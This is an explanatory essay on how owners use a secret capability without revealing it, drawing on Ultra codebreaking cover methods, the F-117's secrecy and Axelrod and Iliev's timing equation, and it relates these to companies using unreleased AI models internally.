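# Using a Secret Advantage While Hiding It: Ultra, the F-117 and Unreleased AI Models

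## What it means to use an advantage in secret

Some advantages in war and espionage last only as long as the other side does not know about them. A government that can read an enemy's coded messages will probably lose that ability once the enemy finds out and changes the code. Two twentieth-century cases left a detailed record of how governments handled this problem. During the Second World War, Britain and its allies broke many of the ciphers that protected German radio traffic and acted almost daily on the resulting intelligence, which they codenamed Ultra. In the 1980s, the United States Air Force operated the F-117, an attack aircraft that radar had great difficulty detecting, and for five years the government did not admit that the aircraft existed. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models may now be in a comparable position when they use a new model in their own business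 before anyone outside knows about it.

Using a secret advantage can reveal it, but an advantage that is never used is wasted. *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (Axelrod, 1979) treats cracked codes, spies and new weapons as versions of this problem. A state can usually surprise an opponent only by risking the exposure of whatever made the surprise possible, so it has to decide whether to take that risk now or wait in case a more important occasion comes. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) applies the same reasoning to software flaws that an attacker has found and the target has not. The longer the attacker waits, the more likely the target is to find and repair the flaw before the attacker can use it.

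Secrecy can also waste an advantage by keeping it from the people who would have to use it. *Selective Disclosure* (Mahnken, 2020), a study of when states should show or hide new weapons, gives the example of the mitrailleuse, an early machine gun that the French armed forces developed in the 1860s. They guarded it so closely that they had few chances to work out how best to use it, and it made very little difference in the Franco-Prussian War.

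### Clandestine capabilities

Almost every military operation benefits from surprise, so secrecy alone does not set these advantages apart. A new tank or missile still works after the enemy has learned of it, as the political scientists Green and Long note in *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017). Other capabilities may stop working altogether. A clandestine capability is one that loses much of its value once a rival learns of it and can respond. *Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2020), in a definition that Mahnken quotes, explains that such a capability usually depends on "some enemy vulnerability that can be repaired once it is discovered". The repair, such as a new cipher or a new kind of radar, is a countermeasure.

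In the 1960s, for example, the United States could track Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles, and its leaders kept this secret because they feared the Soviets would make the submarines harder to find. After a spy ring revealed the secret, the Soviets built missiles with a much longer range and moved their submarines closer to home, where Soviet forces could protect them, as Long described in an interview for International Security's *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021). The United States took years to regain part of its advantage.

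The definition requires that the rival learn of the capability and be able to respond, and a long time may pass between the two. A software company can sometimes close a security hole by changing a few lines of code, but a country whose air defences depend on thousands of radars cannot replace them as quickly. Ultra was an advantage that the rival could have ended fairly quickly. Harry Hinsley, who worked on German ciphers during the war and later wrote the official history of British intelligence, judged in *The Influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (1993) that if the Germans had confirmed the breach, they would have taken steps, "not easy but not impossible", to make the ciphers safe.

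The F-117 fits the definition more loosely, because secrecy lengthened its useful life but the aircraft did not depend on secrecy from day to day as Ultra did. In a 1985 estimate cited by Mahnken, American intelligence expected Soviet air defences to remain vulnerable to stealth aircraft for at least another decade, even though the Soviets already knew such aircraft were coming. The F-117 was highly effective in the 1991 Gulf War, more than two years after the Pentagon had acknowledged its existence.

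### Four things an owner can hide

Owners seldom have to choose between telling everything and telling nothing. The naval strategist Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, suggested that a state could show rivals what it is able to do while withholding the technical data behind it. An owner can try to keep each of the following facts hidden:

- that the capability exists
- how well it performs
- that the owner is using it
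- that it was the source of a particular result

The American government made only part of its stealth program public. In August 1980 Defense Secretary Harold Brown announced that the United States was developing stealth technology that would significantly alter the military balance. The Pentagon did not disclose that it was building operational aircraft with it, and the F-117 remained secret for another eight years.

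A capability's performance can stay secret after its existence becomes public, and its owner may even prefer this. Green and Long argue that in the 1980s the United States apparently let the Soviets learn that stealth worked while feeding them misleading information about how it worked. Their evidence includes the account of a man who helped design the deception for the CIA, so the broad outline is better established than the details.

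Britain had to hide the fact that it was using Ultra. German cipher experts knew that their enemies would try to read their messages, and they expected some of their machines to be captured. They reasoned that a captured machine would let the enemy read only one network, and only for a short time. They did not realize that Britain was reading many networks, week after week.

The result of using a secret advantage is often impossible to hide, but its source can still be concealed. When British forces sank a supply ship on its way to North Africa, the Germans and Italians knew about the sinking. The British could conceal only how they had known where to look, and they did it by arranging a cover source, a believable alternative explanation such as a reconnaissance flight. The cover mattered because a rival who can't explain a result will start asking what could have caused it, and may then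 discover that the capability exists.

### Enigma, stealth and internal use

Enigma was an electromechanical cipher machine with a keyboard. When an operator pressed a letter, current ran through a plugboard that swapped pairs of letters, a set of wired rotors that scrambled the letter again, and a reflector that sent the current back along a different path. A lamp then lit up to show the enciphered letter. The rotors moved as the operator typed, so the same letter came out differently the next time. According to the museum at Bletchley Park, the country estate that housed Britain's codebreakers, the version German forces used most could produce about 10^23 different encryptions. A receiver with the same settings could reverse the process, but anyone else had to find the settings first.

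Germany ran as many as fifty Enigma networks at a time, for its army, air force, navy, railways and secret service. Each network had its own settings, or key, which changed at midnight, so codebreakers who understood the machine still had to solve each network afresh every day. In July 1939, Polish codebreakers told their British and French counterparts everything they knew. Tony Comer, a former historian of Britain's signals intelligence agency, writes in RUSI's *Poland's Decisive Role in Cracking Enigma and Transforming the UK's SIGINT Operations* that there is no reason to think the British would have succeeded without this help. Bletchley Park then built its own electromechanical machines, called Bombes, to search for each day's settings. Once the staff had found a network's settings for the day, they could read every further message on it as soon as a listening station picked it up.

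Hinsley put the output at 30,000 decrypts (deciphered enemy messages) a month, rising to 90,000, from Enigma and a still more complex German teleprinter cipher together. From these, Allied commanders learned, for example, when supply ships would sail for North Africa, how much fuel the German army there had left, and where German U-boats (submarines) were waiting for convoys. Before the Normandy landings of June 1944, the Allies listed the German divisions in western Europe, 58 in all. In an earlier lecture, *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (1992), Hinsley said that the list contained only two errors that affected the fighting. Other sources contributed to the list, but Ultra made the Allies sure of it.

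This supply of information could stop overnight. In February 1942 the German navy gave its Atlantic U-boats an Enigma with four rotors in place of three, and Bletchley Park could not read their messages again until December.

The F-117's advantage was a physical design that made it hard for radar to find. A radar sends out radio waves and detects their echoes, and an object's radar cross-section measures how large it appears to the radar. Lockheed, the manufacturer, built the F-117 from flat panels set at odd angles, which scattered incoming waves away from the radar. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Black Jet* (1990) describes further measures: a coating that absorbed radar waves, engines buried deep in the fuselage, and exhaust that mixed with cooler air to reduce the heat that sensors could pick up. Together, the shape and these measures shorten the distance at which defenders can detect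 the aircraft, though they don't make it invisible. Defenders then have less time, or none, to aim missiles or send up fighters. Two smaller test aircraft flew against a range of radars from 1977, including real Soviet equipment, and proved almost undetectable.

An AI model is a computer program that a company trains on very large amounts of data to write text and software or carry out longer tasks. The company can run the model on its own computers as soon as training ends, and may decide to offer it to customers months later or never. Internal use, or internal deployment, means a company's use of a model in its own work, before or without public release. Engineers might have the model write software, and researchers might use it to help develop the next model. The company could hide the model's existence, its level of ability, its staff's reliance on it, or its part in a particular product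 or discovery. Whether the model is also a clandestine capability depends on what competitors could do about it if they knew, which is much less obvious than it is for a cipher.

### The life of a secret programme

Mahnken identifies five milestones in the life of a weapons programme. Initiation comes when the government authorises the programme, and unveiling when it publicly acknowledges the programme. Deployment comes when the system is ready for operations, and employment when forces first use it in combat. Compromise comes when an adversary learns enough detail about the system to copy or counter it.

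A government unveils an ordinary programme at initiation, when it announces the project and publishes its budget. It unveils a secret programme later, but at no fixed stage. Russia unveiled its Avangard hypersonic glider in March 2018, almost two years before declaring it operational. The United States acknowledged Tacit Blue, an experimental stealth aircraft of the early 1980s, more than a decade after putting it into storage. Unveiling can also coincide with use. When American commandos raided Osama bin Laden's compound in 2011, one of their stealth helicopters crashed there, revealing a previously classified aircraft.

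| Milestone | F-117 | Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation | November 1978 | July 1939, with the Polish disclosure |
| Unveiling | November 1988 | 1970s; widely known from 1974 |
| Deployment | October 1983 | 1940 |
| Employment | December 1989, in Panama | From 1940; first real contribution in spring 1941 |
| Compromise | March 1999, when Serbian forces shot one down | None by Germany during the war |

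The F-117's dates are fairly firm, although Air & Space Forces Magazine puts the go-ahead in December 1978, a month later than Mahnken does. Its unveiling was more gradual than the table suggests. The Pentagon said very little about it in November 1988, and the public did not get a close look until April 1990. The date of compromise is also partly a judgement. Serbia recovered wreckage in 1999 and reportedly passed pieces to Russia, where scientists are said to have used them to improve air defences.

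Mahnken's scheme fits Ultra less well because he designed it for weapons with a formal start and a delivery date. Britain had run a codebreaking office since 1919, and July 1939 is only the most sensible starting point for the work on Enigma. There was also a gap between Ultra's deployment and its useful employment. Bletchley Park read German messages in quantity during the campaigns in Norway and France in 1940, but Hinsley found that commanders could make no practical use of them, because the British lacked both the expertise and the procedures for getting the contents securely to the people who were fighting. Ultra made no real contribution to the war until the spring of 1941.

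Britain had less control over when Ultra was revealed than the Pentagon had over the F-117. History Today's *Beyond Bletchley* (2019) credits the first disclosure to a former insider, F.W. Winterbotham, and official records became available during the 1970s. Germany never discovered the breach during the war. Bombes worked only against Enigma, so they had no further intelligence value once Germany surrendered, and this part of Ultra ended without a countermeasure ever defeating it.

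Ultra and the F-117 differ mainly in whether they were used in war before they were revealed. The Allies used Ultra daily for most of the war and kept it secret for about three decades afterwards. The Air Force kept the F-117 ready for five years without any known combat mission, and first sent it into action thirteen months after unveiling it.

Keeping the F-117 out of combat removed the danger that combat would expose it, but it also meant that the Air Force could not be sure how well stealth would work against a real enemy. The Allies, by contrast, had new evidence of Ultra's value every day, along with a new risk of losing it. The F-117 therefore offers evidence about how to keep a finished weapon secret and what the owner gives up by doing so. Of the two cases, only Ultra offers evidence about whether an owner can keep using a secret capability for years without giving it away.

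## How the Allies acted on decrypts without revealing them

During the campaign in western Europe, Bletchley Park read a German message about a large gathering of vehicles in woods near Marburg, in central Germany. American fighter-bombers attacked the woods, and by the end of the day the Americans claimed to have destroyed more than 400 vehicles, including tanks and armoured cars. When the war in Europe ended, the officers who had handled Ultra for American commands wrote reports on their work. A review of those reports, held in the records of the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, includes the Marburg attack as one of ten examples.

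To act on a decrypt, the Allies had to deliver it to a headquarters in the field without letting the Germans read it on the way. They then had to attack in a way that the Germans could explain without suspecting their ciphers.

### From Bletchley Park to a headquarters

Hut 3 was the section of Bletchley Park that handled decrypted German army and air force messages. It corrected and translated each message and decided which headquarters needed it. Its staff reported what the message contained and left forecasts to others. Most translations for overseas commands went by radio, which the Germans could intercept, so the British enciphered each one before sending it.

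At the receiving end, a Special Liaison Unit (SLU) deciphered each Ultra message. SLUs were small, mostly British detachments that lived alongside each headquarters entitled to Ultra. They held the special ciphers, so every message had to pass through them. They delivered the messages, logged every copy, and at forward headquarters made sure no copy survived. According to the encyclopedia article *Ultra (cryptography)*, a liaison officer normally handed over a summary, stayed while the recipient read it, then took it back and destroyed it.

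These precautions slowed the intelligence down. Armies in the field had to use one-time pads, sheets of random key that the sender and receiver use once and throw away, while larger headquarters used a cipher machine. Pads were more secure, but a machine station could handle at least three times as many messages with the same staff, and bad weather garbled fewer of them. The British had introduced the pad rule in North Africa, where the enemy might overrun a headquarters. According to the review in the NSA's records, they kept it in western Europe after most of the danger had passed, even though forward headquarters needed speed most.

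The Americans added an officer of their own to this system. On 15 March 1944, General George Marshall, the head of the US Army, sent General Dwight Eisenhower, who would command the Normandy landings that June, a letter setting out the terms on which American field commands would receive Ultra. SLUs under British control would carry the messages. An American officer trained at Bletchley Park would join each command to evaluate them, present them in usable form to the few people allowed to see them, combine them with other intelligence, and advise on how to act on them without endangering the source.

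About 28 men served as these Ultra representatives. Only two were regular soldiers, and lawyers formed the largest group. A representative typically worked in a guarded tent or trailer, with maps on folding boards that he could lock shut. The SLU brought him messages about four times a day, and the most urgent ones at once. He signed for each message and, after use, destroyed it or returned it for destruction. Commands gave some representatives misleading titles, such as "Russian Liaison", to satisfy curious colleagues. Many representatives saw an advantage in not fully belonging to the commands they served, because it helped them enforce the rules on officers who outranked them.

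### The people allowed to know

The United States Communications Intelligence Board described the rules on access to Ultra in *US and UK Policies and Practices in the Dissemination of COMINT* (communications intelligence), a secret post-war review that the American government declassified in 2014. Under the regulations for Europe, an army headquarters could show Ultra to its commander, its chief of staff and its heads of intelligence and operations. The commander could ask to add others. Staffs below army level normally received no Ultra.

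To become indoctrinated, an officer learned what the source was, read the regulations, and signed a form acknowledging the penalties for disclosure during and after the war. The SLU sent his name to London or Washington, where officials kept a complete list. When he left his post, he lost access and signed again, and his superiors were supposed to avoid sending him anywhere the enemy might capture him. The War Department's *Security Regulations for Special Intelligence* (1944), which covered the Pacific and Asia, also prohibited giving any officer Ultra solely because of the post he held.

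At the Italian headquarters of the British general Harold Alexander, about sixteen people had access to Ultra. Everyone else left the nine o'clock staff meeting before the intelligence chief gave the part of his briefing based on it. An American visitor noted that more than half of the sixteen were intelligence staff and that very few of the others, Alexander included, ever saw an original message. They relied on specialists to interpret the material.

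A short list of readers could limit gossip, but it did not stop a commander from acting too directly on what he had read. Preventing this was the representatives' most difficult job, according to the review of their reports in the NSA's records. A general responsible for winning a battle sometimes found the temptation almost irresistible, and daily reminders did not entirely remove it. One representative summarized the regulations as five simple rules on a poster in his Ultra room.

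At Marburg the command followed the rules. The chief of staff and the air intelligence officer saw the signal as soon as it arrived early in the morning, and they ordered a reconnaissance flight over an area that included the woods. When the pilot returned and reported a huge concentration of vehicles, the command redirected a squadron of fighter-bombers already nearby. If the Germans had captured one of the attacking pilots, he could truthfully have told them that a reconnaissance pilot had found the vehicles.

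### Five ways to hide the source

USCIB sorted the wartime methods of protection into five types:

- flying or sending out reconnaissance before attacking a specific target
- attributing the information to another kind of source, such as a prisoner or a spy
- attributing it to lower-grade signals intelligence
- putting conclusions into summaries that gave no hint of where they came from
- wording orders so that a captured copy would reveal nothing

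**Reconnaissance.** In an agreement with the British codebreakers, the American War Department (1943) accepted Britain's existing regulations. These prohibited attacking a specific target that Ultra had revealed unless suitable reconnaissance had also taken place. They also ruled out risking the source for "a momentary tactical advantage". An American instruction written in August 1945 for lower-grade intelligence required the reconnaissance to be early enough, and done in such a way, that the enemy would believe it had led to the attack.

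Hiding the source mattered a great deal in the Mediterranean, where the British were attacking the ships that supplied the German and Italian armies in North Africa. From the summer of 1941, Bletchley Park regularly read an Italian shipping cipher. Hinsley put the number of decrypts at 600 in July 1941 and 4,000 a year later. During the British offensive of November 1941, sinkings rose from 20 to 50 per cent of the ships that sailed. According to histories of the campaign, the British sent aircraft over convoys that decrypts had already located, chiefly so that the ships' crews would see the aircraft and think they had led to the attack that followed.

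Winston Churchill, the British prime minister, worried about whether his forces were keeping the decrypts secret. *Churchill and Intelligence* (Gilbert, 2011) describes an exchange from November 1941, when the navy had sunk two convoys bound for Benghazi. Churchill asked Stewart Menzies, the head of Britain's Secret Intelligence Service, about a naval signal from Malta detailing a convoy. Menzies replied that the signal was based on an aircraft sighting, which "quite naturally corresponded" with the decrypts. He didn't explain why the aircraft had been in the right place, but the navy could report the sighting in an ordinary signal because it was real.

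In a popular but poorly sourced story, the British had no time to send an aircraft before sinking a convoy from Naples. They then radioed congratulations to an invented agent in the city, expecting the Germans to read the message and blame a spy. USCIB discussed the use of invented agents in some detail without mentioning this story, and it is not among the examples that the American representatives reported. It may be true, but it should be treated as an anecdote.

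Two other methods that did not require a flight are better documented. In March 1945 a German commander refused to give one army group all the ammunition from two factories, because they were making all the medium howitzer ammunition for the western front. The Allies had known about the factories but not how important they were. Within hours of reading of his refusal, the American Ninth Air Force destroyed both, and it bombed at least two similar targets nearby so that the choice would not stand out. At other times, Allied aircraft were attacking so many villages behind the German lines that a command could add one more to the day's list without giving the Germans any particular reason to ask why it was there.

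A commander could also credit the information to a prisoner, a deserter, a document or a spy. Early in the war the British presented all their high-grade decrypts as reports from secret agents, and "Boniface" became the best-known name for the invented spy. In May 1941 Churchill sent General Wavell, the commander in the Middle East, a translated German message under the prefix "OL", styled as an agent's report. Anyone else who saw it would have assumed it came from a spy. Gilbert shows that Churchill still called decrypts "Boniface" in 1943, in telegrams to generals who knew what he meant.

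The invented source had to be one that could have known the information. An American air unit in Normandy captured a German pilot, who said that his unit was based near a town called Essay. The local intelligence officer, who had no access to Ultra, knew only of an airfield at Lessay and recommended bombing it. The Ultra representative knew from decrypts that the Germans had ploughed up the Lessay airfield and that fighters were using Essay and another field. He could not tell the local officer this, but the prisoner's statement gave him a good reason to have the area photographed. The photographs showed both fields and a third that had not yet appeared in the decrypts, and aircraft attacked all three the next day.

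A cover phrase could also stop working if it was used too often. Allied Force Headquarters' *Security of information derived from Field Intercept Sources* (1943) warned commanders in the Mediterranean to stop using phrases such as "reliable source" to hide that information came from intercepted battlefield messages, because the enemy had learned what they meant. The warning concerned simpler codes than Enigma, but any phrase always used for the same source will eventually identify it.

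The Allies could credit Ultra's discoveries to lower-grade signals intelligence, which the Germans already expected them to use. Both sides listened to enemy radio traffic, and the Germans knew that the Allies did. An army can learn a good deal from this traffic without breaking a difficult cipher, by reading simple codes, studying who talks to whom, or locating transmitters through direction-finding. In direction-finding, two or more stations measure the direction of the same signal, and the transmitter lies where the lines cross.

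In the Atlantic, US Navy commanders at sea received estimates of U-boat positions that came from decrypts but appeared to come from direction-finding. USCIB found that much of the navy credited its success against submarines to excellent direction-finding. The Germans concluded that the Allies had developed much better devices for detecting submarines at long range. These explanations were partly true, because the Allies were improving their equipment, and Hinsley counted better radar and direction-finding on escort ships among the causes of the U-boats' defeat in 1943.

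USCIB overstated the case when it claimed that no suspicion of the truth ever reached the enemy. As Gilbert notes, decrypts in March 1943 showed that the Germans had become suspicious of how much the British knew. Germany also investigated the security of Enigma more than once, but the cover kept it from concluding that the Allies were reading Enigma messages.

On land, the same method let intelligence officers present facts from Ultra as guesses. When German jets began flying on the western front, Allied listeners noticed that ordinary fighters took off at the same time and stayed behind the lines, but they could not tell why. Ultra revealed that the fighters were guarding the airfields while the jets took off and landed. The intelligence staff of the Ninth Air Force could then issue this as its own interpretation of the radio traffic. Direction-finding often narrowed a German unit's base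 to a small area with several airfields. Ultra identified the right one, and the staff could present that as a guess too.

Many officers needed to know what Ultra had revealed but were not allowed to know about Ultra. For each planned parachute or glider operation, the First Allied Airborne Army prepared two assessments of the German air force. It based one entirely on Ultra for the general staff and wrote the other in general terms for lower-level commanders.

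Intelligence officers at Allied headquarters in the Mediterranean used a more elaborate method to hide what they knew about German troop movements. If they learned from Ultra that a division was moving to the front, they first looked for a genuine aerial photograph or prisoner's statement that suggested the same thing. If they found nothing, they might write that the Germans had suffered losses and would probably send reinforcements, then name five divisions that could be coming, including the one they knew was on its way. They could be more specific as evidence from other sources came in.

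Intelligence was most exposed when it reached the people who would fight, because the enemy might capture them or their papers. Orders based on Ultra could never give the exact time, date or place of an enemy operation, or name a ship that only Ultra had revealed. Briefing officers could tell pilots only what they needed for the mission, and only if another source might have supplied it. In the Pacific, the US Navy gave its submarine commanders specific information about targets without saying where it came from, and often added American slang to make the messages look less like intelligence reports. Only one or two officers on each submarine saw the messages.

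Allied Force Headquarters gave examples of how to turn intercepted battlefield messages into orders without including the exact times. If an intercept showed that an enemy unit would leave a hill at dusk, the order should tell the troops to stay in close contact with the unit and attack if it showed signs of withdrawing. If an intercept showed that an enemy attack had been delayed by two hours, the order should say that reconnaissance had found a large enemy concentration and that the troops should prepare for an attack within the next three hours. The soldiers would do roughly the right thing at roughly the right time, but neither they nor anyone who captured the order would learn the exact hour from it.

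After reviewing all this, USCIB concluded that the late-war regulations had protected the source while allowing the greatest possible use of the intelligence. USCIB was assessing its own side's work, and the field officers whose reports it used were less confident. Most of them found substantial security fairly easy to achieve but perfect security impossible.

Much of Ultra's value also came from uses that needed little or no disguise. The American representatives generally thought Ultra was more useful as a check on other intelligence than as a source of targets. Headquarters received a huge number of reports from prisoners, spies and pilots, many of them wrong, and Ultra helped the staff choose the right ones. Near Colmar, in eastern France, agents kept reporting large German forces. Ultra contradicted their reports, so the Americans did not commit troops they needed elsewhere, and this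 left the Germans with almost nothing to investigate.

At sea, the Allies used decrypts to steer convoys away from waiting U-boats. Hinsley cites an estimate that this saved about 350 ships in the second half of 1941. Meeting no convoy gave a U-boat captain little reason for suspicion, because the Atlantic is so large that he would often have met none anyway.

### How cover limits suspicion

When an attack needed explaining, its effect on the enemy's beliefs depended on what explanations were available besides a broken cipher. Some invented numbers show how much difference an aircraft could make. Suppose a German staff officer thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the British have broken his cipher. If the cipher is safe, he expects attackers to find a convoy without an aircraft appearing first on 5 per cent of voyages, through luck or a spy in the port. If the cipher is broken and the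 British do nothing to hide it, he expects this on 80 per cent of voyages. Such an attack is therefore 16 times as likely if the cipher is broken as if it is safe.

The officer multiplies his odds by 16 for each such convoy loss. He starts at 1 to 99, so the first loss brings him to 16 to 99, a probability of about 14 per cent. A second brings him to 256 to 99, or about 72 per cent.

If the crews saw an aircraft each time, the officer learns much less from these losses, because aircraft find convoys whether or not anyone has broken a cipher. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that each loss is only 1.1 times as likely if the cipher is broken as if it is not.

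| Convoys lost | Suspicion if no aircraft was seen | Suspicion if an aircraft was seen each time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 14% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 72% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 98% | 1.3% |

Greater confidence in the cipher protects the British for only about one more convoy. An officer who starts out a tenth as suspicious, putting the chance that the cipher is broken at 0.1 per cent, still reaches about 20 per cent after two unexplained losses and 80 per cent after three.

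Even good cover carries some risk, because each use raises suspicion slightly and the increases add up. After fifty losses with an aircraft seen each time, the officer's suspicion would pass 50 per cent. He might notice that British aircraft were finding convoys more often than ordinary searches should. An owner who uses a secret constantly therefore needs disguises that are believable together as well as individually. It would help if aircraft also appeared on days when there was nothing to attack.

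The example treats each loss as separate evidence, which probably makes the officer too quick to suspect his cipher. In practice, one wrong explanation can account for many losses. If he believes that a spy is watching the harbour, or that the enemy has a new kind of radar, the next sinking will seem to confirm it. The German belief in long-range detection devices helped the Allies in this way in the Atlantic.

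### What the precautions cost

The disguises also misled some people on the Allied side. John Tiltman, a senior British codebreaker, described to USCIB what happened when Britain presented decrypts as reports from secret agents. Recipients who knew the truth used the reports properly. Others guessed it and sometimes used the reports carelessly, because the codebreaking organisation had no control over people it had never formally told the secret. A third group believed the cover story and threw away some of the best intelligence of the war because they did not trust spies. Britain dropped this disguise by the end of 1943, apparently for political reasons and not because it had failed as cover.

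Britain and the United States had agreed not to share Ultra intelligence with anyone else unless both consented. When the French First Army fought under American command in 1944 and 1945, it received no Ultra as such. On the few occasions when something was urgent, the American Ultra officers put together a roughly accurate story from agents' reports and air reconnaissance and passed that on. One of them wrote that Ultra rarely, if ever, directly benefited the French.

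The French also could not tell why American estimates deserved more trust than their own. They believed that the Germans facing them had about four times their strength, while the Americans insisted on about a quarter. According to the same officer, the French protested indignantly for around six months before they began to have some confidence in the American figures. USCIB concluded that the French were "not particularly handicapped", because American officers who saw Ultra were guiding their operations. The review did not include the view of the French, who might have judged this differently.

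The First Tactical Air Force, which supported the same front, had a joint French and American staff, so its commander kept all Ultra material out of the building. Only three of its officers had access, and they went to another headquarters each morning to be briefed. The Ultra officer complained that there were just enough Frenchmen to make the normal system impossible but too few to give the Americans the advantages of a real joint headquarters.

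Protecting the source caused some routine delays. Where a ground and an air headquarters shared one SLU, they could be many miles apart, and a representative might spend much of his day fetching and returning messages. He could make only one delivery a day, and the review in the NSA's records acknowledged that some intelligence may have arrived too late to use. Commanders also passed up some attacks because they had no suitable cover.

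The Americans had already seen how badly secrecy could go wrong. Before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, they were reading Japan's diplomatic messages, under the codename Magic, and showing them to very few people. A joint committee of Congress that investigated the attack after the war agreed that Magic had to stay secret, but found that officials had apparently cared more about hiding that they had broken the codes than about using the messages. Many policymakers in Washington had not known the most relevant information about Japan. The committee concluded that the restrictions had gone too far, and it did not need to show that wider circulation would have prevented the attack to reach that conclusion.

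It also thought officials could have avoided much of the problem by paraphrasing the messages well enough to hide where they came from. The army and navy had changed their rules soon after Pearl Harbor. By May 1943, according to USCIB, their rules were practically identical to the British ones, which let commanders pass the substance of a decrypt to people who would never see the original.

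## When a target is worth risking the secret

Good cover reduced the risk that an attack would expose Ultra but never eliminated it, so commanders had to judge whether a particular convoy or ammunition factory was worth that risk. The British regulations prohibited endangering the source for a brief tactical gain but did not specify how large a gain would be enough.

They faced the timing problem that the political scientist Robert Axelrod described in 1979 for cracked codes, spies and new weapons. One of his examples was the double agent, a spy who appears to serve one side while serving the other. If his controllers use him to pass on a false report, the people he deceives may stop trusting him once they find out. The controllers therefore want to save him for a lie that matters, but the enemy may discover him first.

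Axelrod illustrated the problem with a die. Each roll represents an occasion to use the secret, and a higher number represents a more valuable occasion. In his original game, the player had to pay to keep waiting. On average, a player would make $7 by acting on the first roll, make $8.25 by waiting for a three or better, and lose $3 by holding out for a six.

The best policy in a game like this is to set a threshold. The owner decides in advance how valuable an occasion must be, acts whenever one is at least that valuable, and otherwise waits. Axelrod proved this for his kind of model, but also showed that a threshold is not always best in a broader class of models, where one situation influences the next.

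The owner of a secret has to ask how much using it would change the outcome of a battle, as well as how much that outcome matters. Axelrod pointed out that a secret about tank operations would be worth little in a battle fought mainly in the air, even an important one.

### Putting a value on a secret

Axelrod and Iliev developed the argument into an equation in 2014. They had software flaws in mind, but nothing in the mathematics depends on computers. They divide time into periods, such as years, and use five quantities:

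- The stakes are what the owner would gain by using the capability in the current period.
- The threshold, T, is the lowest level of stakes at which the owner will use it.
- Survival if used, S, is the chance that the capability will still work next period if the owner uses it now.
- Survival if unused, P, is the chance that it will still work next period if the owner leaves it alone.
- The discount factor, w, is how much a gain next period is worth compared with the same gain today. At w = 0.9, a gain of 10 next year counts as 9 now.

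(Axelrod and Iliev call S "Stealth" and P "Persistence".) The owner knows the current stakes and how often high and low stakes tend to occur, but not when the stakes will next be high.

Let q be the chance that the stakes reach T in any one period, and let G be the average gain when they do. Raising the threshold T lowers q and raises G, because the owner acts less often and only when the stakes are higher.

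Now let V be the value of holding the capability at the start of a period, before the owner knows the stakes. With probability q, the stakes are high enough and the owner acts. This brings in G on average and leaves a chance S of still having the capability next period, when it will again be worth V. Discounting that future value gives G + wSV. With probability 1 − q, the owner waits. Waiting brings in nothing now but leaves a better chance, P, of having the capability next time, which is worth wPV. Putting the two possibilities together gives:

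V = q(G + wSV) + (1 − q)wPV

V appears on both sides because an owner whose capability survives is back in the same position one period later. Collecting the terms that contain V gives the solution:

V = qG / [(1 − wP) + qw(P − S)]

The numerator is the average gain per period. The first term of the denominator, 1 − wP, reflects the value the capability loses even if nobody uses it, because it may stop working and later gains count for less. The second term, qw(P − S), is the extra loss from using it.

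In this example, the roll of an ordinary die sets the stakes in each period, w is 0.9 and P is 0.8. Using the capability halves its chance of survival, so S is 0.4. If the owner uses it whenever the stakes are 3 or more, q is 4/6 and G is 4.5. The top of the fraction is then 3 and the bottom is 0.28 + 0.24 = 0.52, so the capability is worth about 5.77. No other threshold gives a higher value.

The table also gives the results if better cover raises S to 0.7, and if the stakes vary much more. Axelrod and Iliev suggest payoffs of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 to represent international affairs, where the most important events matter far more than typical ones. The last column applies their equation to those payoffs.

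| Act on this face of the die or higher | Payoffs 1 to 6, S = 0.4 | Payoffs 1 to 6, S = 0.7 | Payoffs 1 to 32, S = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5.47 | **9.46** | 16.4 |
| Second | 5.75 | 9.39 | 17.8 |
| Third | **5.77** | 8.82 | 19.2 |
| Fourth | 5.43 | 7.69 | **20.3** |
| Fifth | 4.58 | 5.91 | 20.0 |
| Sixth | 2.94 | 3.39 | 15.7 |

With the better cover, the owner should act every time, even for a stake of 1. With the uneven payoffs and the weaker cover, the owner should wait for the fourth face or higher, which pays at least 8. Half of all rolls qualify, so q is 1/2, and their average payoff, from 8, 16 and 32, is about 18.67. The top of the fraction is then 9.33 and the bottom is 0.28 + 0.18, or 0.46, which gives about 20.3.

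Using the capability lowers its chance of survival from P to S, so the owner loses w(P − S)V in future value with each use. The owner should act when the stakes are higher than that loss. In the first column the loss is about 2.08, so a stake of 2 is slightly too low. In the second it is only 0.85. The secret is worth more in the second case, yet the owner should use it more freely, because each use puts so little of that value at risk. In the last column the loss rises to about 7.3, so the owner should not act for a stake of 4.

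Good cover therefore makes it rational to use a secret often, while rare but very large stakes are a reason to wait. An owner may have both good cover and such stakes. With the uneven payoffs and S at 0.7, the best threshold is the third face, so the owner should sometimes leave even a well-covered secret unused.

The chance that an unused secret survives, P, also matters, because a secret that probably won't last should be used soon. With an ordinary die, if P is only 0.1 and S, the chance that the secret survives being used, is half of that, the owner should act on every roll. If P is 1 and S is 0.5, the owner should wait for at least a 4.

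The Allies had several reasons to use Ultra often. Cover kept the risk from most individual attacks small, and the Allies could lose a network whatever they did, as happened when the German navy added a fourth rotor. If they had saved Ultra for one great battle, they might have lost it before the battle came. There was more reason to save the F-117, since it would probably keep most of its value for years if it stayed out of combat. This may explain why the United States left it out of the 1986 raid on Libya.

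Owners also have to consider how long they may wait for an important event, because the secret could be discovered first. Axelrod noted that if the risk of discovery is the same each year, the risk between one important event and the next is much larger in peacetime, when such events are rare. A government that expects a long peace therefore has a reason to use the secret for something smaller, such as influencing what its rival spends on defence.

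A rival that sees only minor attacks in quiet times may think it has seen what the owner can do, when the owner is waiting to use its secret on something more important. Axelrod warned that leaders may be most overconfident in predicting their opponents when the stakes become large.

### Estimating the numbers

The equation depends on S and P, which are hard to estimate for any real secret. Axelrod and Iliev offer some evidence on both for software flaws. Over three years, other people independently rediscovered only about 3 to 5 per cent of the hundreds of flaws found in the Firefox and Chrome browsers, so P for an attack based on those flaws would have been close to 1. Attacks using previously unknown flaws lasted 312 days on average, which gives some idea of S. No comparable statistics exist for broken ciphers.

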